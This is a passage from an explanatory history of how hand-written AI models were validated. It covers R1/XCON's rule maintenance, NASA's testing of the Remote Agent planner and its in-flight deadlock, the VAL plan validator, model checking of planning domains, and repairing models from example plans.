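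By that summer, McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten the program that the six experts had tested, using a newer version of its programming language. They dropped about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was complete and 50 that looked up component data. They removed another 150 by merging duplicates, generalizing and simplifying, and added about 50 new ones, which left 500. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than the original prototype. McDermott concluded that adding rules one at a time, as experts think of them, makes a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one such rewrite.

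By December 1980, R1 had 850 rules, about 350 of them added since June. Only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps found through problem reports. The other 250 met new demands, and these alone enlarged the rule base by half in six months. About 50 dealt with incomplete orders, 100 with special instructions from customers buying many similar machines, and 100 with the layout of cabinets in the customer's room.

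### Keeping thousands of rules up to date

At first McDermott corrected the rules himself on monthly visits. Digital then set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules and three to help other departments use the program. Polit says most of them were engineers with no AI expertise, and that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system and warns that a system without updates will quickly become obsolete.

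*R1 Revisited*, a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Digital's Judith Bachant, covers the program's first four years in use. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a chapter of an online history of AI, summarizes their account. By November 1983, R1 could configure every system that Digital sold in significant numbers and had about 5,500 component descriptions. Wrong or missing rules could become rare, but missing component descriptions and product changes kept causing problems. Former technical editors now reviewed R1's output and reported its errors to the developers. R1 had processed tens of thousands of orders, but these covered only some of the configurations that customers could request.

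R1's accuracy did improve, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The figure is second-hand and the notes don't define accuracy, but it would still mean 20 to 50 faulty configurations in every thousand. McDermott had warned in 1981 that R1 would always make some mistakes. He worried that its supporters saw it as a program that would eventually be finished, when it was more like a human expert who keeps learning and making mistakes.

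| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half the rules changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 60 a week. They considered the program's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change.

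Digital therefore developed RIME, a new rule-based language meant to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues compared the two versions before the successor was finished, so they could assess RIME's potential to make changes easier but not how well it would work over years of maintenance.

No single person could keep up with all of Digital's product knowledge, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), which cites Bachant on this point. The R1 project grouped its rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. Ideally, someone correcting a rule about disk drives would then have to understand only the rules in that module.

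Wright and colleagues faced the same problem at AT&T, where some telephone equipment changed almost as fast as Digital's computers. Their program, PROSE, kept product descriptions separate from the configuration procedure. For example, one kind of shelf had seven slots for two types of circuit pack, so the combined number of packs could not exceed seven. This constraint holds whatever order the program works in, and a product expert can check it without knowing the program's strategy. AT&T's product experts took part in code inspections, and the software detected many contradictions automatically. PROSE could also use the descriptions to check configurations made by hand.

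Some of PROSE's constraints came from the marketing department or made manufacturing cheaper, so an engineer could not have derived them by studying the equipment. As with the legal holds in the office example, someone has to find out when such a rule changes. Automatic checks for contradictions won't detect the change, because an accurate description of last year's product is still consistent.

### How long a validation result lasts

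A validation result applies to one version of a model, used for one purpose during one period. R1 changed so fast that a result would soon be out of date. If each change had been equally likely to affect any rule, half the rules would be untouched after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The changes probably clustered around new products, so some parts of the rule base would have gone unchanged for much longer. To rely on an old test, an overseer would need to know which rules the test had exercised and whether anyone had changed them since.

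Adding a rule to R1 could change when an existing rule applied. R1 gave priority to the more specific of two applicable rules, so a new rule about one model of disk drive could override an older rule about disk drives in general. The older rule would then stop applying to some orders it used to handle, even though its text had not changed, and a reviewer who read only the edited lines would miss this.

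A model can also become wrong without any edits. When Digital introduced a component that was not in the database, R1 became less complete. Similarly, if the office's supplier turned the backup service into a live mirror in June, a model that the records manager had approved in January would become wrong.

McDermott regarded the problem reports as a way of testing R1 continuously. They worked because people noticed many mistakes when supervisors inspected the diagrams and technicians then had to build a computer from them. Someone has to check for less noticeable errors, such as the deletion of a file on hold, on a schedule and after every change to the model or the systems it describes.

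Maintainers can also rerun past cases after each edit, as MYCIN's programmers did, but the stored answers need updating too. Once a manufacturer withdraws a cable, every saved configuration that includes it is wrong, and a program that still produces those configurations will pass the test.

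## The Remote Agent: testing a planner before it flew a spacecraft

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on its way to an asteroid. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) calls this the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft. The agent's planner searched a hand-written symbolic world model, and the spacecraft carried out the plans without anyone reviewing them. R1's supervisors could catch a faulty diagram before a technician used it, but the Remote Agent's developers had to find the model's faults before the flight. They tested far more systematically than the developers of MYCIN or R1 had, and published detailed figures on what the tests found and how much work the testing took.

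### Tokens, timelines and constraints

Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed sequence of commands with fixed times. The Remote Agent received goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the agent's parts worked together. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn the goals into a plan. A second program, the executive, broke each planned activity down into commands. A third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with the predictions of its models. If a fault made the plan unworkable, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

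The planner's model differed from the PDDL example in the first section because it had to represent time. It had timelines for different aspects of the spacecraft, such as the direction it pointed in, its camera and its engine. Each timeline consisted of tokens, and a token stood for an activity or a state that lasted for some interval, such as "pointing at Earth" or "turning from Earth to an asteroid". The rest of the model consisted of constraints on how tokens could fit together. Here is one of them in simplified notation:

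```
SEP_Thrusting (heading, level, duration)
    met_by         SEP_Standby
    meets          SEP_Standby
    contained_by   Constant_Pointing (heading)
    power          2416 watts
```

SEP is solar electric propulsion, the ion engine. One token "meets" another if it ends exactly when the other begins, and "met by" is the reverse. Suppose the planner schedules thrusting from 10:00 to 14:00. The engine must then be on standby immediately before 10:00 and immediately after 14:00, and the spacecraft must hold the same heading throughout the thrusting. If the spacecraft is pointing at Earth at 9:00, another constraint requires a turn between the two headings, so the planner adds one. If the attitude control software gives the length of the turn as 20 minutes, the turn must start by 9:40. The planner continues, backtracking when it gets stuck, until every token satisfies its constraints or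 time runs out.

As with the missing precondition in the office example, leaving out the line about pointing would have let the planner schedule a turn during thrust.

### Why the checker needed a second specification

A planner can fail by finding no plan within the time limit, which a timer can detect, or by producing an incorrect plan. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a planner's plans will be correct if the planner obeys the model, the model guarantees the requirements, and the requirements are complete and accurate. They thought proving that a model guarantees the requirements was almost certainly impossible in general, so they tested sample plans instead.

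The planning team wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements such as "for every x there is a y". Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of the requirements. A program then checked every test plan against the logical versions.

Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe this checker. It loaded a plan into a database and ran each requirement as a query, taking about two minutes for a typical plan. It also translated the model's own constraints, more than 200 of them, into queries. One of these required every idle period in the engine's schedule to run straight into a period of thrust:

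> Each idle segment meets a thrust segment.

Checking plans against the translated constraints could show whether the planner had obeyed its model, but not whether the model was right. Smith and colleagues wrote that "there is little point in validating the model against itself." The separate requirements, like the office's rule that no file on hold leaves the disk, let the checker test plans against a standard independent of the model.

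Ben Smith, the planning expert who ran the tests, found another use for the checker. The planner's language was so restrictive that the modelers sometimes had to split one simple constraint into several. The database's query language was more flexible, so Smith could write the original constraint as a single query and check the plans against it, which could expose mistakes in the splitting.

The second specification was not fully independent of the model, because the planning team had developed both. Any misunderstanding the team had about the spacecraft could enter both, and the engineers' review was the main protection against that. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements may have been incomplete and that the English and logical versions may not have matched.

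A plan can also pass a check only because the constraint never applied to it. If the engine never idles, the plan automatically satisfies every constraint on idle segments. The checker reported these cases separately so that testers could see which constraints a plan had exercised.

### Choosing a few hundred cases from more than a billion

Testers of conventional flight software try to cover every path through the program. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, rejected this approach because the Remote Agent had to cope with too many situations. The Remote Agent's testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera and the length of turns, and picked a few values for each, which still allowed more than a billion combinations.

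They therefore used all-pairs testing, in which every pair of values for two different parameters occurs together in at least one test case. Suppose there are only three parameters. The camera's switch is off or ready, the camera is healthy or faulty, and the spacecraft points at Earth or in the direction for thrusting. There are eight combinations, but four cases cover all the pairs:

| Case | Switch | Camera | Pointing |
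|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | healthy | Earth |
| 2 | off | faulty | thrust |
| 3 | ready | healthy | thrust |
| 4 | ready | faulty | Earth |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. A bug that appears whenever the switch is ready and the camera is faulty will show up in case 4. But if the bug appears only when the spacecraft is also pointing in the thrust direction, none of the four cases will trigger it.

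The saving is much larger with more parameters, because the number of cases grows only as the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred cases can cover all the pairs in a system with 80 parameters.

When an all-pairs case failed, the cause was often hard to find because the case differed from a normal situation in several ways at once. The team therefore added an all-values set, which changed one parameter at a time from a baseline that had already produced a valid plan. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases. With case 1 as the baseline, the example again needs four cases: the baseline, one with the switch ready, one with a faulty camera and one with the spacecraft pointing in the thrust direction. If one of the last three fails, the changed value must be responsible. However, this set would miss the bug that needs both a ready switch and a faulty camera.

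Smith and colleagues write that they ran 289 cases, but their tables list 126 all-pairs and 119 all-values cases, which together with 22 tests of the planner's interfaces make 267. The text may count the interface tests twice, which would explain the difference of 22. Bernard and colleagues give a third figure, 269.

### What the tests found and missed

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs into four types. Convergence bugs kept the planner from finding a plan in time, and correctness bugs produced wrong plans. Interface bugs affected the planner's connections with other software, and engine bugs were in the planning program itself. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

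| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways | Share found by the two systematic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The systematic tests found 88 per cent of the convergence and correctness bugs combined, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. Most of the bugs they found took just one unusual value to trigger. Convergence bugs more often depended on a combination of values, perhaps because they tend to arise when several constraints interact.

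These are percentages of known bugs, and nobody knows how many others there were. The 97 per cent for convergence bugs is probably too high even for known bugs. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that problems discovered outside formal testing led to 22 requests to change the planner in early 1999, the vast majority because it had failed to find a plan in time. The table lists only one convergence bug found outside formal testing, so it apparently leaves these failures out.

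One of the bugs that pairwise testing missed depended on three quantities: how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next period for taking navigation pictures began, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. Such a bug might appear only when, for example, starting the engine and turning take almost exactly the time available. The developers found this bug by luck while integrating the software. The testers could have identified the dangerous values from an equation relating the three quantities, but they had picked values by intuition, without analysing the model's constraints.

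The testers had also assumed that no turn would last longer than 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Testing more combinations of the values they had chosen would not have exposed this error, because none of the turn durations was long enough.

In March 1999, two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 restricted what the Remote Agent could do. They did not want it to switch off the camera, because of possible thermal effects, and they limited thrusting to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for its asteroid. The team had based most of their tests on a six-day scenario, which they now had to replace with a two-day one. Smith and colleagues write at one point that the new mission profile exposed no new bugs. But they also report that the tighter schedule removed the slack between activities and caused new convergence failures, and Nayak and colleagues agree.

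The team had no time to repeat the whole test suite, so it concentrated on the moment at which a fault might force the planner to make a new plan. This could be any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. The developers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the resulting plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between those times. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or about 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared a contingency procedure in case that happened. Choosing a small number of informative tests would have been much harder if the developers had not been able to read the planner's model.

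### Half the effort went into keeping up with changes

The team released a new version of the software every six to eight weeks, and each round of planner testing took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the cases and the checker took half a day of that. Testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, a week and a half reviewing the checker's output, and a week filing and closing bug reports. The checker could detect a violated requirement, but a person had to work out the cause.

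About half of the effort came from changes to the planner's inputs and interfaces, including the definitions of tokens in the model. Updating the tests for a change usually took a day or two. Most of the time went into debugging the updates and finding undocumented changes. If a tester missed a change, a case could run with the wrong input, so a good planner could fail or a faulty one could pass.

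R1's rules changed largely because Digital kept introducing new products, whereas the Remote Agent's planner had to model only one spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Bernard and colleagues say that for a year and a half the developers changed the model only to make the planner's search more efficient, not because they had learned anything new about the spacecraft. Even these changes required more testing.

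By January 1999, the team no longer automatically fixed the bugs it found. A board of senior team members reviewed 66 proposed changes to the Remote Agent and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Each fix would have produced a version that nobody had fully tested, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the flight scenario so that the bug would not be triggered.

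### No way to measure coverage

The tests gave the flight managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". They also knew of no coverage measure for a planner's domain model. Ordinary software has such measures, such as the proportion of lines of code that the tests have run. The Remote Agent's testers could show that they had covered every pair of their chosen input values, but not how much of the model those inputs had exercised.

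They propose counting the constraints that the test plans use, with each way of filling in a constraint's variables counted separately. The checker already recorded which constraints a plan exercised, so some of the necessary data was available. They also propose finding goals that compete for a resource, such as electrical power, and testing each kind of conflict. Either measure would reveal gaps in the testing, and testers could then fill the worst ones or warn the project manager which goals to avoid. Neither would reveal a constraint that the model's author had forgotten, because both cover only what is in the model.

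Ten years later, *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) reported that engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center still checked planning models against flight rules by hand, relying on their own expertise with no guarantee of coverage. PDVer generates test cases from the rules instead of the model, so it can look for behaviour that a rule prohibits but the model allows.

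### The deadlock in flight

The experiment began on Monday, 17 May 1999. Almost immediately, the planner's search diverged from the path it had taken in a ground test the day before, which alarmed the team because conditions seemed identical. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later discovered that the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

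On Tuesday morning, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine when the plan required it. The fault was in the executive, not in the planner or its model. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan because two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for the other.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) explains how this happened. One thread repeatedly checked whether a new event had arrived. If none had, it slept until the next one, then signaled the other thread. During the flight, an event arrived in the brief interval between the check and the sleep, so the thread missed it and stayed asleep. The other thread could not produce another event until the sleeping thread signaled it, so neither could continue. The programmers should have made the check and the decision to sleep a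 single step that nothing could interrupt.

This deadlock depended on very unlikely timing, so it had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The team had designed its formal tests for the models and expected those tests to also test the underlying programs. Bernard and colleagues concluded that validating the models was not enough.

In 1997, two years before the deadlock in flight, researchers at Ames found five errors in another part of the executive, one of which had the same pattern as the deadlock. They used SPIN, a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. For programs with several threads, it tries every order in which their steps can occur. The researchers spent about 12 person-weeks writing a simplified version of the code in SPIN's language and about a week checking it. They were evaluating the technique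 and had no mandate to check the whole executive, and the code that failed in flight did not exist yet.

After the failure, some of the same group tried to find its cause without help from the Remote Agent's developers. They knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. They noticed code that resembled the 1997 error, and over a weekend they used a model checker to confirm that this code could deadlock.

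The developers had found the bug themselves and written a fix by Tuesday afternoon, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They instead approved a new six-hour scenario with the old code, judging that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in such a short time. During the run on Friday, a lost message left the Remote Agent with incorrect information about the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the experiment met all of its remaining objectives. Those objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as making a new plan after a simulated failure, so meeting them is little evidence of how often the Remote Agent would have failed on a longer mission.

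### Model checking the models

Researchers also applied model checking to the Remote Agent's models. Livingstone's models suited this technique because they described each component as a machine with a few possible modes, such as a switch that could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off.

The planner's model was harder to check because it included continuous time. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund translated a small model of the same kind for UPPAAL, a model checker that handles clocks. In their example, a rover must drive to a rock and then immediately pick it up, which takes three to nine units of time. UPPAAL found a sequence of states that led to the goal and matched the planner's own plan. It can also find activities that can overlap when they shouldn't, which suggests a missing constraint, or states that the system can never reach, which suggests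 that some constraints contradict each other.

Khatib and colleagues could translate only models of limited size. Complete planning models were much too complex, so someone would first have to simplify them, and model checking could not find a fault in any constraint that the simplified version left out.

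## Planning languages and plan validators: checking plans against a model

The Remote Agent's testers had to build their own plan checker because their planner used its own modelling language. When many planners read the same PDDL files, one independent program can check all their plans, as long as everyone agrees on what the files mean.

Entrants in the third International Planning Competition, in 2002, produced several thousand plans, far too many to check by hand. The organizers had already defined the semantics of PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL with time and numbers. Howey and Long (2003) write in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that this agreement on what counts as a valid plan made their automatic checker, VAL, possible.

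Writing down a formal semantics was not enough to make everyone interpret the language the same way. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, point out that few people read a formal semantics in detail. Even a proof that a planner returns only correct plans depends on how whoever wrote the proof understood the language. Two teams that interpret a construct differently can each prove their own planner correct, and only a shared validator will show that they disagree.

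### How VAL checks a plan

VAL takes a domain model, a problem and one or more plans. It checks that the files are well formed and that every object has the right type. It then works through each plan in order, starting from the problem's initial state. At each step it checks the action's preconditions and, if they hold, applies the effects to get the next state. After the last step it checks whether the goal holds.

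Suppose a planner's whole plan for clearing the minutes from the office disk is `delete(minutes)`. By default, VAL reports only that the plan has failed. In verbose mode, it names the failing action and shows how the state would have to change, here by setting `backed-up(minutes)` to true. If a precondition has several parts that must all hold, VAL lists those that fail. If any one of several parts would be enough, it lists them as alternatives. King's College London, which hosts the tool, gives the example of an action that is possible if a person has a certain book and it is open, or if the book is not worth reading. If the person has the book but it is closed and worth reading, VAL suggests opening it or making it not worth reading.

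VAL treats prohibitions the same way. For `delete(contract)`, its advice would be to set `backed-up(contract)` to true and `on-hold(contract)` to false. Howey and colleagues intended such advice for human planners, who could judge it, but they had also begun to automate repairs when only one action could achieve the missing condition. If the office model had a `lift-hold` action, an automatic repair could insert it into the plan and take the contract off hold.

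VAL can also contain bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that optimizations in its code sometimes obscure how the code relates to PDDL's semantics, so VAL might not apply exactly the intended rules. They argue for a formally verified validator. Even a perfect validator would accept the plan to delete the contract under the shortened office model, because it checks the plan only against that model.

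### Durations and continuous change

In PDDL2.1, an action can take time, with conditions at its start, conditions at its end, and an invariant that must hold in between. Suppose a backup takes 20 minutes and the file must stay on the disk throughout. VAL splits the backup into a start and an end, and tests the invariant after every other action in between. If the plan deletes the file ten minutes in, VAL rejects the plan.

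For quantities that change continuously, the model gives their rates of change. For a car, speed is the rate at which distance grows, and acceleration is the rate at which speed grows. If the car starts at distance d₀ with speed v₀ and its acceleration a is constant, then after time t its speed is v₀ + at and its distance is d₀ + v₀t + ½at². Howey and colleagues prove that all such quantities are polynomials in t if no quantity's rate of change depends on that quantity, even indirectly, and the rates use only ordinary arithmetic without dividing by a changing quantity. Circular dependencies can produce exponential or trigonometric functions, and the 2004 version of VAL could handle only some of these.

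Testing an invariant only at the start and end of an action can miss a violation in the middle. Suppose t² − 9t + 14 must not fall below zero between t = 0 and t = 10. It equals 14 at the start and 24 at the end, but it factors into (t − 2)(t − 7), so it is negative between 2 and 7. VAL therefore looks for the points where the expression crosses zero. In Howey and colleagues' version of this example, the invariant is also satisfied at any time after 1 and up to 8. That interval includes every time when the expression is negative, so the invariant holds throughout.

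VAL was used on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum. Overlapping activities could push the charge below that minimum partway through a plan, and VAL could find when this happened. When an invariant is too complex to check, VAL has an option to assume that it holds and continue. An overseer told that a plan is valid should therefore ask whether anyone used that option.

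### Checking the model without a plan

Other programs look for faults in the model itself. The simplest use static analysis, which examines the text without running a planner. Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, list errors that such tools could detect. Their paper's list, as summarized in sino-huang's reading notes (2023), includes definite errors, such as using a predicate with the wrong number of arguments or declaring two types to be subtypes of each other. It also includes warning signs:

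- a predicate that nothing uses
- a predicate that no action changes
- an effect that never changes the state
- an action that makes the same fact both true and false
- a precondition that can never hold.

A person has to judge these warnings. In the original office model, no action changes `on-hold`, which is correct because only the lawyers can impose or lift a hold. The action `delete(contract)` can never run, which is also correct. In the shortened model, no action mentions `on-hold` at all, so a check for unused predicates would flag it and lead the modeler to the missing line. The check catches this error only because the modeler declared the predicate and no other action uses it. If a `move-to-archive` action correctly tested for holds, the warning would disappear and `delete` would still be wrong.

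Sleath and Bercher collected 56 deliberately flawed domains and ran well-known planning tools on them. According to sino-huang, no tool found every error and none was strictly better than another, so a modeler can benefit from using several. Some errors also take a lot of computation to detect. For example, proving that a precondition can never hold may be as hard as planning.

A more powerful check uses an invariant of the domain, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. McCluskey and colleagues describe GIPO, a modelling environment that tested whether each action preserved the invariants. In the office, one invariant is that every file on hold is on the disk. This is true at the start. Backing up a file changes neither its hold nor its presence on the disk, and a file can be deleted only if it is not on hold. No sequence of actions can therefore break the invariant,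 however many files there are. Under the shortened model, this argument fails at `delete`, the faulty action. A failure does not always indicate a fault, because an action might break the invariant only from states that never occur.

Programs can also work out invariants from a model. The *KEPS 2011 Proceedings* (2011) include a method by Bernardini and Smith for doing this in domains with time. If the program cannot establish an invariant the modeler expects, such as that a truck is never in two places at once, the driving action may be missing an effect.

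A problem's initial state can be wrong too. Grundke et al. (2026) developed a way to test whether a problem belongs to its domain, and found inconsistencies in a planning competition's benchmarks.

### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Model checkers can search a domain model for a sequence of actions that violates a safety property. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, used two model checkers on a planner for Mars Express, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars. They checked both its model and its plans, which needed separate checking because some rules were not in the model. For example, the requirement to leave two to five orbits between maintenance periods was in the program that searched for plans, so someone reading only the model would not have seen it.

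A model checker can also report violations in sequences that a planner would never return. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) describes an earlier study of a system with a buffer for four blocks of data. The planner's goal was to schedule five activities that each produced a block. The model checker found a sequence that used both data-consuming activities while the buffer was empty, then filled the buffer with four blocks and had no room for a fifth. This sequence violated the required property, but a planner would never return it because it does not reach the goal. A modeler who tries to rule out such sequences may add unnecessary restrictions that block good plans.

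Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to search only for violations on the way to a goal. If p is the safety property and g is the goal, the model checker tests the formula

p′ = ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

where F means "at some point". A counterexample to p′ must violate the safety property and also reach the goal. They also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal holds, because a planner would stop there.

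They tried this on a domain from a 2014 planning competition, about divers who photograph an underwater cave. A diver can carry four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. Divers can surface only at the entrance, after decompressing. The safety property is that a diver underwater anywhere but the entrance always has a full tank available. The goal is to photograph location L1, next to the entrance, and return to the surface. Shrinah and Eder ran four checks, all with the model checker Spin and all but the third also with the planner MIPS-XXL.

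| What the search had to satisfy | Counterexample | Why no planner would return it |
|---|---|---|
| Violate the safety property | Prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L1 | The diver takes no photograph |
| Also take the photograph | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photograph | The diver does not return |
| Also return to the surface | Prepare four tanks, complete the dive and decompress, then enter the water again and swim to L1 | The planner would have stopped after the first dive |
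| The same, but stop at the goal | None | |

The last result means the model is safe for this property and goal if the translation into Spin's language was correct, which Shrinah and Eder did not verify.

The second counterexample still matters to an overseer because nothing in the domain model requires the diver to return. Shrinah and Eder dismiss it because a goal that leaves the diver underwater is not legitimate, but each problem's author then has to remember to include the diver's return in the goal. If an agent takes its goals from users, someone will eventually ask for the photograph without asking for the diver to return.

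Results for one goal also may not apply to another. In the shortened office model, if the goal is to clear the minutes, the only plan without unnecessary steps backs up the minutes and deletes them. The model therefore meets Shrinah and Eder's definition of safety, even though the contract is unprotected. Their definition excludes plans with unnecessary steps, and they limit their method to planners that never produce any. However, a search that stops at the goal could still return a plan that deletes the contract first and then the minutes, so a tool would need a separate test to exclude it.

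Covering a whole domain means repeating the check for every goal, which Shrinah and Eder think is practical when an application has few kinds of goal. In their experiments, the method sometimes examined more states than an ordinary search, because after finding a violation it still had to find a way to the goal.

### What makes a domain model good

McCluskey and colleagues proposed definitions for the qualities that a model should have. Completeness, which the first section introduced, is one of five.

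| Quality | Definition | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything the model states is true according to the requirements | People compare the two, unless the requirements are in a formal language |
| Consistency | Some interpretation makes all the model's statements true | A program can look for contradictions in the model alone |
| Completeness | The model yields all acceptable plans and no others | A program can compare plans with formal requirements, but exhaustive checks are feasible only for small models |
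| Adequacy | The modelling language can express the requirements in enough detail | People compare the language with the requirements |
| Operationality | A particular planner finds an acceptable plan within set limits | Run the planner, then judge the plan |

Consistency is the easiest to check automatically because it does not depend on what anyone wants. That also makes it a weak test, which even the shortened office model passes. Adequacy can fail even when the author makes no mistakes. For example, if actions take time and the language has no durations, no author can write a complete model in it.

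A model can be complete without being accurate. It might contain a false action that never affects the plans for the problems in the requirements, so the error would do no harm until someone gave the planner a new kind of problem.

McCluskey and colleagues report that people often validate a model just by checking whether a planner produces an acceptable plan from it. This test shows that the model allows one good plan, but not that it rules out bad ones. Three years later, *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (2019) noted that planning researchers still had no unified view of what a good model is.

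### Repairing a model from good and bad plans

Once someone knows that a model is wrong, a program may be able to suggest a correction. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) reviews methods that change an existing model until it meets some requirement. Most make an unsolvable problem solvable or a given plan work. Bercher and colleagues knew of no method that could take a general rule, such as "no file on hold leaves the disk", and change the actions to enforce it, so the modeler has to supply examples instead.

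In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) correct a planning model using plans that should work and plans that the model allows but that should fail at a particular step. Their program searches for the smallest set of changes to the model that gives the right result for all of these plans. Each change adds or removes one predicate in one action's preconditions or effects.

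Applied to the shortened office model, the method would work like this. The records manager supplies the plan `back-up(contract)`, `delete(contract)` and marks the second step as one that should fail. Any of four single changes would block it:

- require that the file is not on hold before `delete`
- require that the file is not on the disk before `delete`
- require that the file has no backup before `delete`
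- remove the effect of `back-up`, so that no file ever gains a backup.

All four changes are equally small, but only the first makes sense. The manager then adds a plan that should work, `back-up(minutes)` followed by `delete(minutes)`. The last three changes would block this plan too, so the program is left with the correct one.

Lin and colleagues tested their program on 15 standard domains in which they had planted random errors. Averaged over the domains, it corrected 44 per cent of the errors, compared with 26 per cent for an earlier method using only plans that should work. About two-thirds of each method's changes were correct. Their figures show that this share rose in five domains, stayed the same in three and fell in seven, although they write that it rose in more than half.

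The goal of a repair is to make the model handle every example correctly, but a model can do that with more than half of the planted errors still in it. Rerunning the examples would not reveal those errors. Finding them would require new plans that exercise other parts of the model.

The program did much better on three domains in which Lin and colleagues had removed conditions by hand, such as the rule that a robot can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. It found every error and made no wrong changes. The earlier method found nothing to repair in two of the three, because every plan that should work still worked. Removing a precondition allows extra plans without blocking good ones, so examples of good plans cannot expose the error.

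The missing hold is an error of this kind. Lin and colleagues have robots in mind, where a failed attempt to pick up an object automatically provides an example of a bad plan. But deleting a file on hold succeeds, so a person who knows about the hold has to mark the plan as bad.

### How well readers find faults

People who argue for readable models assume that readers notice mistakes, but few researchers have measured this. In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) tested eight people who knew a related programming language but had learned PDDL only from a 30-minute video. Each had six minutes to find 17 errors in a 54-line domain. They found 7.6 on average in plain text, and 10.3 in a similar domain when an editor coloured the correct parts of the code. Two people found all 17 errors, both with the colouring.

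These were beginners working quickly, so experts with more time would probably do better. But syntax colouring helps people find misspelled keywords, missing brackets and misplaced expressions. The shortened `delete` action is valid PDDL, so the editor would colour it as usual, and the reader would have to notice that a line is missing.

Strobel and Kirsch also tested a diagram of a domain's types. It helped people answer most questions nearly twice as fast, but it didn't help with the one question that also required reading the actions. Most participants assumed the diagram would be enough and lost time before looking at the code. An overseer who relies on a summary of a model could make the same mistake.

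Language models could do some of the reading. *ALPSBench* (2026) tested nine of them on 24 new PDDL domains, including their ability to detect faulty actions. All nine did significantly worse with less specific prompts. An overseer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a domain model can give only a general prompt.

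## Why hand-written models lost ground

Someone has to write the model that a plan validator checks plans against, and by the end of the 1980s fewer researchers wanted to do this. Harmon (2017) recalls in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?* that most AI researchers had by then moved from rules to approaches that seemed more promising for learning.

People have blamed the decline of hand-written models on the work of getting knowledge from experts and keeping it up to date, and on brittleness, meaning that a system fails on cases just outside those its author had in mind. They have also blamed bad management and competition from learning methods. Some philosophers and social scientists made a more basic objection, that much of what people know cannot be written down. Most of the evidence concerns expert systems, which businesses bought in much larger numbers than planners,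 so it is only indirect evidence about the domain models that planners use.

### What became of the early commercial systems

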